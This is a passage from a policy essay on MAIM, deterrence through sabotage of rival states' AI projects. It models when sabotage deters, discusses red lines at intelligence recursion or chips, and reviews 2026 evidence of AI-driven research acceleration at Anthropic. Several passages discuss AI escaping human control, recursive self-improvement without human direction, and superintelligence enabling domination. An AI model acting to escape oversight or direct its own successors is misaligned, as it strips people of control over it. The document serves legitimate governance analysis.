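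The chance q also depends on whether the rival is willing to attack. If an attack would work 90 per cent of the time, but the racing state thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that its rival will launch one, then q is 0.54. Better cyberweapons would not raise q above 0.6.

### Why restraint has to bind both sides

The calculation so far assumes that a state is safe if it stays out of the race. But fear of being dominated by a rival can drive a state to race as well as to sabotage. Suppose that staying out carries a 30 per cent chance that the rival builds superintelligence and dominates the state, an outcome valued at −100. Staying out is then worth −30. If entering the race removes this danger, even when saboteurs wreck the state's project, a failed bid is worth −20. The state therefore prefers to race even if its project is certain to fail (q = 1).

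The result depends heavily on how exposed a state is to its rival after a failed bid. If it is as exposed as if it had never tried, a failed bid is worth −50, and the threat deters when q exceeds about 0.87. If the failed bid halves the danger, q must exceed 0.96. Fear of the rival makes deterrence harder in both cases. It makes deterrence impossible if the state keeps its engineers and most of what they learned, and stays close enough to its rival to avoid domination.

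If both states hold back, the danger from staying out largely disappears and the required q returns to 0.83. A government that wants its threat to work therefore has to limit its own project too. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But Delaney thinks a Chinese government worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on Chinese AI in exchange for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for Washington to agree.

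Other analysts reach a similar conclusion through different arguments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see mutual deterrence as a way to slow both countries, whereas a race would speed them up. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a standoff based on threats of sabotage as a possible default, but one that is stable only if each side can both see and sabotage the other's work.

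That last condition is hard to meet because the states involved are not alike. Russia could threaten an American AI project but has no comparable project of its own to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Russia would give up little by agreeing to hold back, but the threat of counter-sabotage would not restrain it much either.

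Even two similar states would be tempted to break an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns chips that could help enforce AI agreements, sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1, of winning a race at some multiple of that, and of a catastrophe at 0 for everyone. The temptation also depends on the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win.

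Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and an uncontrolled race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the rival detects cheating quickly, the cheater has roughly an even chance of winning, so cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, less than keeping the agreement. If the cheater can build a long lead before the rival notices, and its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28, more than keeping the agreement. A promise of mutual restraint may therefore fail without good detection, even when both states would rather keep it.

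### Whether halting is cheaper than being sabotaged

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, the RAND analysts, raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its superintelligence programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. Since the outcomes are about the same, the state might as well try to build superintelligence.

In the model, this means C is close to 0. If C is 5, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to remove the incentive to race, and if C is 0, it has to succeed every time. The objection applies to denial in general, because a burglar who loses nothing by trying a locked door will try it whenever it might be open.

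Hendrycks and Khoja respond partly by narrowing the threat. They would reserve the most severe sabotage for especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and leave states free to develop AI in other ways. A state that gave in would therefore keep most of its AI industry.

This is their better argument, and the model shows how much it could help. Suppose that the permitted AI work is worth 40 to a state, and that a bid for superintelligence exposes all of it to attack. A failed bid still loses the state 20, but restraint now gains it 40, so sabotage deters if q exceeds 0.5. If the saboteur wrecks the forbidden project but leaves the permitted work alone, q must exceed 0.75. Both thresholds are easier to reach than 0.83, provided that rivals can tell permitted from forbidden work.

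They add that a state that races despite the threat and ignores demands for inspection would reveal its intentions, so its rivals could justify stronger measures. This may be true, but it is a separate benefit from deterrence. If a state races anyway, the threat has failed to deter it, and its rivals are left to carry the threat out, which is slower and more dangerous.

### The saboteur's own calculation

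A racing state has no reason to fear a threat that its rival would be foolish to carry out. Sabotage makes sense for the rival only if the harm it expects to avert is greater than the expected cost of a war. Let H be the harm that the saboteur expects from the project if it does nothing, w the chance that sabotage leads to war, and W the cost of that war. Leaving aside the cost of the operation itself, the condition is

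qH > wW

Suppose a government sees a 50 per cent chance that the rival's project will end with the rival dominating it, an outcome again valued at −100, so that H is 50. Sabotage that works 80 per cent of the time averts an expected harm of 40. If a war would do harm of 500, sabotage is worthwhile only when the risk of war is below 8 per cent. If a war would do harm of 2,000, the limit is 2 per cent. Sabotage that only delays the project averts less harm, so the acceptable risk is lower.

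MAIM may not need the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter the racing state, but that state can use the threat to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which they read as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. As an alternative strategy, they describe Washington committing in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects and protecting those projects better. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff without agreed rules.

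Supporters of MAIM can answer that a covert operation carries much less risk of war than a missile strike. That is a good reason to expect cyberattacks, but the operations governments are most willing to carry out usually do the least damage, which limits what the threat can achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which they think would be dangerously unstable.

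### Abecassis's checklist

Abecassis's essay for MIRI brings these problems together in a list of seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn partly from Mazarr's earlier work on the subject:

1. The unwanted act is impossible without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It has a credible ability to carry out the threat.
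5. It has a credible will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other state would gain.
7. The other state responds to costs and benefits.

He illustrates the terms with the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The unwanted act is a large-scale attack, and beginning that attack crosses the red line. The threat includes American military intervention and severe economic penalties, which go well beyond making the invasion fail. The invasion would be easy to recognise, whether or not the United States carried out its threat.

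For AI, Abecassis considers the first three conditions the greatest weakness of MAIM, because progress towards superintelligence is gradual and difficult to observe from abroad. On the fourth, he expects sabotage to delay a project but not stop it. He is less pessimistic about the fifth because, although attacking openly would take resolve, a government could start with small attacks and gradually convince its rival that it was serious.

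In his sixth condition, Abecassis weighs the threat against the prize. He thinks a state that expects the winner to dominate the loser permanently will not give up because of a delay. To deter such a state, its rival would probably have to threaten things unrelated to AI, or even general war. MAIM would then rely on punishment, which strategists often consider more likely than denial to cause escalation.

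In the model, punishment is very effective. If a state loses 400 instead of 20 when its bid fails, sabotage and its consequences need only reach it one time in five to deter it. But an attack that inflicts a loss of 400 is much more likely to start a war than one that inflicts a loss of 20, so the saboteur is less likely to launch it. Steps to satisfy Abecassis's sixth condition therefore tend to weaken the fifth. The nuclear powers faced the same difficulty when they threatened wars that would have destroyed their own countries. But their threats had to be believable only as a response to an attack, while MAIM requires threats that are believable as a response to a research project.

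Abecassis's last condition gives MAIM some support. Governments are often cautious, and may refuse a gamble that looks favourable on average. If saboteurs stop three bids in four, the bid in the original example is still worth 10 on average, but leaders who would have to explain the loss of an enormous investment might decline it. However, a government convinced that its rival is about to win may take risks it would never normally consider, and one that relies on private companies may be afraid to restrain them. Abecassis does not think that either China or the United States would be content with second place, and he concludes that the standoff would be highly unstable.

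In RAND's mathematical model of the AGI race, each government's decision also depends on how it perceives the benefits of moving first and the risks of acceleration. This makes any general answer uncertain. A threat that would deter a government worried mainly about losing control of AI might have no effect on one worried mainly about losing to a rival.

### What Delaney's estimate measures

Delaney's estimate of about 25 per cent rests on judgements like these. Delaney gives a 70 per cent probability to the first premise, that China would fear disempowerment, and expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, which supports it. But more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralise every Chinese nuclear weapon.

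Delaney puts the chance of effective Chinese sabotage at 60 per cent. A government will take large risks to preserve its sovereignty, but China might also fear escalation or trust its own companies to catch up. Delaney gives an American retreat the same chance, and thinks the American public cares more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominance. American leaders might still dismiss China's warnings, since it has issued many "final warnings" with little result.

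Delaney describes the product, 25 per cent, as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. By Delaney's own definitions, however, such a delay requires only the first two premises, whose combined probability is 42 per cent. The lower figure better fits the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then gives way.

Two commenters on the essay disagreed with its numbers in opposite directions. One put the first premise at 90 per cent, the chance of low-level sabotage at 95 per cent and American restraint at 70 per cent, which multiply to about 60 per cent. This commenter expected years of persistent cyberattacks while both countries kept advancing. The other thought 70 per cent was much too high for the first premise, because ageing party leaders would find the danger outlandish and Chinese technology executives could always assure them that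 the gap was small.

If Delaney's figure of 25 per cent is roughly right, the threat of sabotage looks like a weak deterrent. An American government that took 25 per cent as its chance of failure would be deterred only if it expected to lose more than three times as much from a failed bid as it would gain from a successful one. Its losses could be that large if failure meant a major war, but not if it meant a few ruined training runs.

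### Whether China sees the same standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM can begin without a treaty, as long as states recognise the situation they are in. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as aware of this situation as American ones. There seems to be no prominent Chinese response to MAIM by name, so evidence for this assumption has to come from what Chinese officials and institutions say about advanced AI in general.

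Mazarr, summarising reports on Chinese official thinking, finds little sign of the alarm that MAIM requires. Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual, and think that using AI across the economy matters as much as having the most capable model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is correct, the United States has less to fear from holding back and is therefore easier to deter. But China is also less likely to threaten war over superintelligence if it does not expect it soon.

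There is better evidence of Chinese concern about losing control of AI. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers American researchers were warning about. Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay by Qing Yuan (青原) on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

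jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of Chinese reactions, reports the view of the China analyst Matt Sheehan that this is the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The survey also cautions that the essay may express the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that it does not call for a slowdown. Chinese companies seem less worried. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and the chief AI scientist at Tencent calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The survey's impression is that these companies expect AI to match human abilities but do not yet think much about superintelligence.

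The *Qiushi* essay supports one of the two motives in the MAIM argument. If Chinese leaders share the essay's concern, they have a reason to object to an American intelligence recursion even if they trust American intentions. The essay gives much less support to the other motive. Its complaints about foreign governments are about export controls and clubs that shut out developing countries, and it does not discuss what would happen if only one state had superintelligence.

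The essay also does not propose anything like sabotage. Its closing part, which Qiushi's website (求是网) reprinted in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends working through the United Nations and other international bodies, and building trust through projects on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. It calls for safety limits that nobody may cross and for keeping AI under human control, but it also opposes putting one country's security above another's and urges governments to stop treating AI as a weapon in their rivalries. The essay suggests that Beijing currently presents loss of control as a reason for cooperation. It does not prove that China would never sabotage an American project, because a government can say all this in public while preparing cyberattacks in secret.

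The United States and China have begun to discuss limits on AI. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

An unspoken Chinese plan to disable an American recursion would not discourage Washington from starting one, even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that analysts in Beijing privately understand the logic of MAIM. The Soviet Union could let American planners see and count its missiles. China would have to persuade American leaders that it could disrupt their projects and was prepared to do so, preferably without revealing the security weaknesses it meant to use.

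## Where the red line would lie

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project needs a trigger, but progress in AI has no moment as unmistakable as a missile launch. Models improve gradually, at many tasks at once, and developers use each version to help build the next. A government that wants to deter its rival has to choose the point at which it would act, and the rival has to know roughly where that point is.

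### The proposed threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues place the red line at an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without people directing the work. They distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do, in which people use AI to write code and run experiments but decide for themselves what to try. Their example of a recursion is a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times, which would nominally equal the labour of a million researchers. The argument would hold with a far smaller speed-up, since progress ten times as fast would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

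This line limits what a state does with its AI, but not how capable the AI may be. A state could own a model able to do research alone without crossing the line, as long as it kept people in charge of the model. Some recursions might even be acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter a fast recursion by one state acting alone, but they end their paper by imagining a slow one under international supervision.

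Hendrycks defended the choice in a post that Abecassis quotes in his essay for MIRI. He wrote that the most credible path to superintelligence is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, and that this would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja agree with critics that some other triggers, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful.

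### Too late, or too gradual to notice

Abecassis objects that a government which waits for a recursion has waited until the last possible moment. Nuclear analysts use the word "breakout" for a country's dash from permitted activity to enough material for a bomb. Abecassis thinks the AI equivalent could be extremely short, because a system that writes ordinary software by itself might also be able to build a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. If the recursion took days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond.

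A developer might also cross the line so gradually that no one could identify the moment. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated salami tactics with a child told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper, and before long the parents are shouting at it not to swim out of sight. An AI company could similarly let AI systems run experiments overnight, then choose the experiments, then propose the design of the next model while an engineer approves each step. If the engineer's review shrank from a week to an hour to a glance, no single change would look like a reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney ask where on such a path China would draw its line against the United States.

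AI research is also hard to separate from other software work. Much of it is programming, so a company that trains a better coding model for its customers also gets a better research tool, even if that wasn't its aim. A red line that covered such work would have to cover most frontier development, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave alone.

Testing a finished model doesn't solve the problem either. After the main training run, developers train the model further and connect it to software that lets it use tools and work for longer on its own. Abecassis points out that these additions can raise its abilities considerably, in ways the developers cannot fully foresee. A model that passes a test might therefore be able to run a recursion months later.

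AI researchers disagree about red lines. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that people fear. Another worried that a line drawn too early would handicap useful work. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

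This trade-off applies to the recursion line. In May 2026, METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One of its criticisms was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. A rival watching only for full automation would also miss this speedup.

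### Schelling on conspicuous limits

Schelling argued that wars often stay limited without a treaty because enemies who can't negotiate settle on limits that stand out to both of them, such as a river, a border or a type of weapon. Neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. He observed that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" leads to arguments about how much, where and in what circumstances.

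Schelling explained the line between nuclear and conventional weapons in the same way. The Davy Crockett, a small American nuclear weapon of the 1960s, exploded with the force of 10 or 20 tons of TNT, far less than an ordinary bombing raid. Governments nevertheless treated it as different in kind, and he thought the main reason was a shared tradition that nuclear weapons *are* different.

By this test, "fully autonomous" is a better line than "AI does 70 per cent of the research", because it marks a difference in kind. But a ban on full autonomy forbids only the last step in automating research, and a developer that keeps one engineer in the process can claim never to have taken it. The equivalent of "no gas", which any use at all violates, would be "no AI in AI research", and every leading developer crossed that line years ago.

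### Kennedy's warning over Cuba

Republicans accused Kennedy of ignoring Soviet arms shipments to Cuba. Under this pressure, he said on 4 September 1962 that the United States had no evidence of offensive missiles there, but that if this changed, "the gravest issues would arise". Nine days later he said that the United States would do whatever it had to if Cuba became a significant offensive base for the Soviet Union.

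The warning was reasonably clear, but it failed to deter the Soviets. Khrushchev had decided in the spring to send the missiles, and the first ones reached Cuba within days of Kennedy's statement. Soviet officials described the weapons they were sending as defensive. Ted Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter and adviser, later said the president had drawn the line where he was confident the Soviets would not go. Sorensen suggested that if Kennedy had known 40 missiles were coming, he might have drawn the line at 100.

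When Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October, he told his advisers that he should have said the month before that he didn't care. Because he had given the warning, he thought doing nothing would now increase the danger. The line had more influence on Kennedy than on Khrushchev. Getting the weapons out took a naval blockade, the threat of invasion, a promise not to invade and a private assurance about American missiles in Turkey.

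After that, the Soviet Union mostly respected the line. In 1970 American aircraft photographed a Soviet submarine base under construction at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast. Nixon's government objected, and Moscow stopped the work. Moscow tested the line again in 1972, when a Soviet submarine armed with ballistic missiles called at a Cuban port. But the Soviet Union never put land-based nuclear missiles on the island again.

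Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection that sabotage would come too late by saying that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. In the Cuban missile crisis, about six weeks passed between the arrival of the first missiles and Kennedy's announcement of the blockade, so a government that moved at the same speed could act within that time. But a recursion running at ten times the ordinary pace would make more than a year's progress in those six weeks. Whether that delay would be too long depends on how close the project was to superintelligence when the recursion began, which nobody may know.

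### The moving lines around Iranian enrichment

Uranium enrichment resembles AI progress more closely than the Cuban missiles did, because both are matters of degree. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of the useful isotope, power stations typically use fuel at 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs generally use about 90 per cent. Governments have drawn lines at several points in between.

| Year | The line | What Iran did |
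|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching | Kept enriching, and in 2010 went up to 20 per cent |
| 2012 | Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran must not finish enriching a bomb's worth of uranium to the 20 per cent stage | Kept its stock below that amount but installed thousands more centrifuges |
| 2015 | The nuclear agreement allowed 3.67 per cent and a stock of 300 kilograms | Kept to the limits until 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement, and reached 60 per cent in 2021 |
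| 2025 | The United States demanded no enrichment at all | Refused, and Israel and the United States bombed its plants |

The 2015 limits held best because Iran had agreed to them in return for sanctions relief and inspectors could measure compliance to the kilogram. When the United States withdrew and reimposed sanctions, Iran had little reason to stay within the limits and exceeded them one at a time. The 2006 demand was for Iran to give up something it already had, and the penalties were not enough to make it do so.

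Iran kept its stock of 20 per cent uranium under Netanyahu's limit by converting some of it into a form less suitable for further enrichment. But its new centrifuges shortened the time it would need to make a bomb, so it still moved closer to the outcome he feared. The percentages can also mislead, because enrichment gets easier as it goes on. Reaching 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

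In April 2025 Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, suggested that Iran might go on enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent, then said the next day that it had to stop enriching altogether. A state that doesn't know which red line is in force has trouble complying, even if it wants to.

### Ambiguity and early sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja give more weight to a different reply, that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also work with vague terms such as "reasonable". In Hendrycks and Khoja's version of MAIM, states would begin with deliberately vague lines and clarify them through continuing talks.

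Schelling's work gives this some support. He compared the brink of war to a steepening slope where a person can't be sure which step will make them slip, and he thought that sharing such a risk could make both sides cautious. But a person on a slope can see which way is down, while a developer that doesn't know whether its rival objects to coding agents, giant data centres or secrecy can't tell which steps are dangerous.

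In the best-known case of strategic ambiguity, the response is vague but the trigger is clear. The United States doesn't promise to fight for Taiwan, but everyone would recognise an invasion. In the cyber case, a nationwide blackout would also be hard to miss, but ambiguity has not prevented preparation for an attack. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. MAIM, however, has to deter preparation. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, because a court can decide what "reasonable" means, but no court has authority over the United States and China.

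Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, a state can use early acts of sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. This can backfire. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, a level it had never tried before. If the attack was a message to slow down, it had the opposite result. Kennedy's blockade worked better as a message, but he explained it on television, said exactly what he wanted removed, and left Khrushchev a way to comply.

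### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

By late 2026 the question of where AI assistance ends and recursion begins had become a practical one. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

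Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

- Capabilities depend on the amount of computing power as well as on better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
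- Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at very roughly ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. If these numbers are roughly right, AI had already multiplied a leading laboratory's effective labour by about ten while people were still in charge.

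*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The company could have a model able to replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or it could observe or expect a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. On 10 November Anthropic told American regulators that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. An assessment it had published the day before found that its newest model did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing the staff.

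An earlier dispute was over an even smaller difference. In August Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version of the same report that made this claim with less certainty, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's line, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. Anthropic has also admitted that in the past it noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

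### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The evidence from the other leading developers is mixed. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities, chose which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system.

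According to the company's November figures, its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, since "recursive self-improvement"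 can mean any use of AI to help build AI. A foreign analyst would still struggle to know which to believe.

### Whether a rival could call it crossed

The answer depends almost entirely on which line the rival had chosen.

| Possible line | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI contributes to AI research | Every leading developer crossed it long ago |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Anthropic has probably crossed it or is about to |
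| AI can replace a laboratory's whole research staff | Anthropic's newest model does not seem close |
| AI systems design their successors without human direction | No public evidence that any developer has done this |

By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, nobody had crossed the line. A government that wanted to say otherwise could argue from the same documents that the crossing came in July, when METR thought it plausible, or in November, when Anthropic announced it. Even with access to internal data, METR produced a confidence interval that ran from well below a factor of two to well above it. A foreign government would be guessing unless its spies had obtained similar data.

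Public information may not even reveal that something has changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration. Only Anthropic's internal models ruled that out. Capabilities are also becoming harder to test, as METR's evaluators acknowledge in the title of another November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

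Intentions are no easier to read. On 2 November Anthropic disclosed that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible, and that it was considering policy changes to keep people in control (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report). Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a business plan built on "closing the loop", with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A suspicious government could take the disclosure as reassurance or the prospectus as a declaration of intent.

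As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly threatened or attacked an AI project because of any of this. Covert action would not be visible, and a large state may need more than a month to settle on a policy. The news reached China by the day after Anthropic's filing, when 杨 published a report on it. 杨 treated the acceleration largely as a matter for investors, asking how safety limits might slow the company's products and whether cheaper AI would reduce its income. The November agreement between Trump and Xi on "joint guardrails" also came with no public mention of sabotage.

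In April 2025, Abecassis asked why states were not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from controls on chip exports. The lack of public warnings since then doesn't refute MAIM, because nobody has provably crossed its line. But if a tenfold increase in research labour does not provoke a public warning, rivals have either set their line very late or not set one.

### Drawing the line at chips

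Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at gathering enough of them in data centres to develop frontier AI. Chip factories and giant data centres are large physical objects, so such a line would be more like "no missiles in Cuba" than a limit on how people and AI divide up their work. Outsiders would not have to judge what a model can do, and they would have time to respond before anyone built the dangerous system.

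The line would also stop a great deal of harmless work. Abecassis acknowledges that it would delay some of the benefits of AI, and that the purpose would shift from deterring misconduct during advanced AI development to preventing that development altogether. This is acceptable to MIRI, which wants a halt anyway, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to go on competing with AI, and the line would give up much of what they hoped to keep.

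An earlier line would also make restraint less attractive. In the earlier example, where a bid for superintelligence put permitted AI work worth 40 at risk, sabotage deterred if it succeeded more than half the time. If a limit on chips reduces the value of that work to 10, sabotage has to succeed more than three-quarters of the time. Saboteurs might manage this, because chip factories and data centres are easier targets than a research practice, but the higher threshold offsets part of the gain from an earlier line.

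The states would also have to keep tightening a red line based on chips. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a limit that blocks the capability today would have to fall to a ninth of its current level in two years. Faster AI research would shorten that time. Each reduction would take away computing power that someone was already using.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not rule out earlier lines. If a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the trigger, they write, better transparency could help states commit to thresholds with wider safety margins. They would start with the late line and move it earlier as inspections improve, whereas Abecassis would start with the early one because he doubts that anyone could enforce the late one. The acceleration at Anthropic supports Abecassis on timing, since the margin has been shrinking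 while no inspections exist. It also makes his proposal more demanding, because each month adds to the chips and data centres that an early line would have to restrict.

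## Seeing what a rival is building

A limit on chips would be easier to monitor than a limit on how laboratories do research, but either would require one government to find out what another country's developers are doing. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats this as the most serious weakness in MAIM. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that the outward signs of AI progress are unreliable and that a government relying on them could make disastrous mistakes.

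### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is surging ahead and sabotages its projects, when China was actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. In his example of a missed breakthrough, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone can respond. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of attacking data centres that merely serve consumers, and want states to find ways to distinguish these from dangerous projects. Arnold doubts that either government could do this accurately and quickly enough.

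Unless its evidence improves, a government can usually miss fewer forbidden projects only by raising more false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is running such a project. Spies would detect a real project 80 per cent of the time, but would also report one 10 per cent of the time when none existed. In 1,000 such situations, they would find 40 of the 50 real projects and raise false alarms in 95 of the other 950 cases, so fewer than a third of the alarms would be genuine. If the government acted on weaker evidence, it might catch 95 per cent of real projects but raise false alarms in 30 per cent of the cases without one, and only about one alarm in seven would be genuine.

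These errors also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, sabotage had to stop more than 83 per cent of bids for superintelligence to deter them. A government that detects only 80 per cent of bids can't do that, even if all its attacks succeed. If it acted on weaker evidence, it would detect 95 per cent, but a state that held back would then face a 30 per cent chance of sabotage anyway. That state would have less to gain from restraint, so sabotage would have to stop more than 88 per cent of bids to deter it. The threat would still work, but almost every alarm would then be false because hardly any state would be making a bid.

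### Software and scattered computers

Satellites can photograph data centres, and customs records can help trace chips. Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on such physical signs, because new algorithms, better model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much. Researchers can make these advances on existing computers, with no change visible from outside the building.

His main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials and investors in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it with much less computing power than American companies used for comparable models. But the month before, the company had published its methods in a detailed report on the model underlying R1, including the number of chips and the estimated cost of training. American analysts could have learned a good deal from that report. The case is therefore good evidence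 that chip counts can mislead, but weak evidence about whether a developer could keep such an advance secret.

The task is larger because AI development is spread across many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites, and there are others in Europe and China. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted inspections could help in the far future, when development needs fewer computers or less centralisation. Arnold objects that nobody has built these tools, and that they might arrive only after AI has passed the dangerous thresholds.

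Arnold expects Chinese spies to have an easier job than American ones, because American companies have neglected security and an open society places more limits on counterintelligence. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, but many release their models openly, which lets American analysts study them.

A developer might also lie. Under MAIM, a state that is ahead has reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage. Soviet leaders instead had reason to exaggerate, and American intelligence was slow to recognize it. At a 1955 air display, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, this gave the impression of at least 20 aircraft and suggested a total force of up to 40. The display set off a series of overestimates of Soviet bomber production.

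### How the missile gap closed

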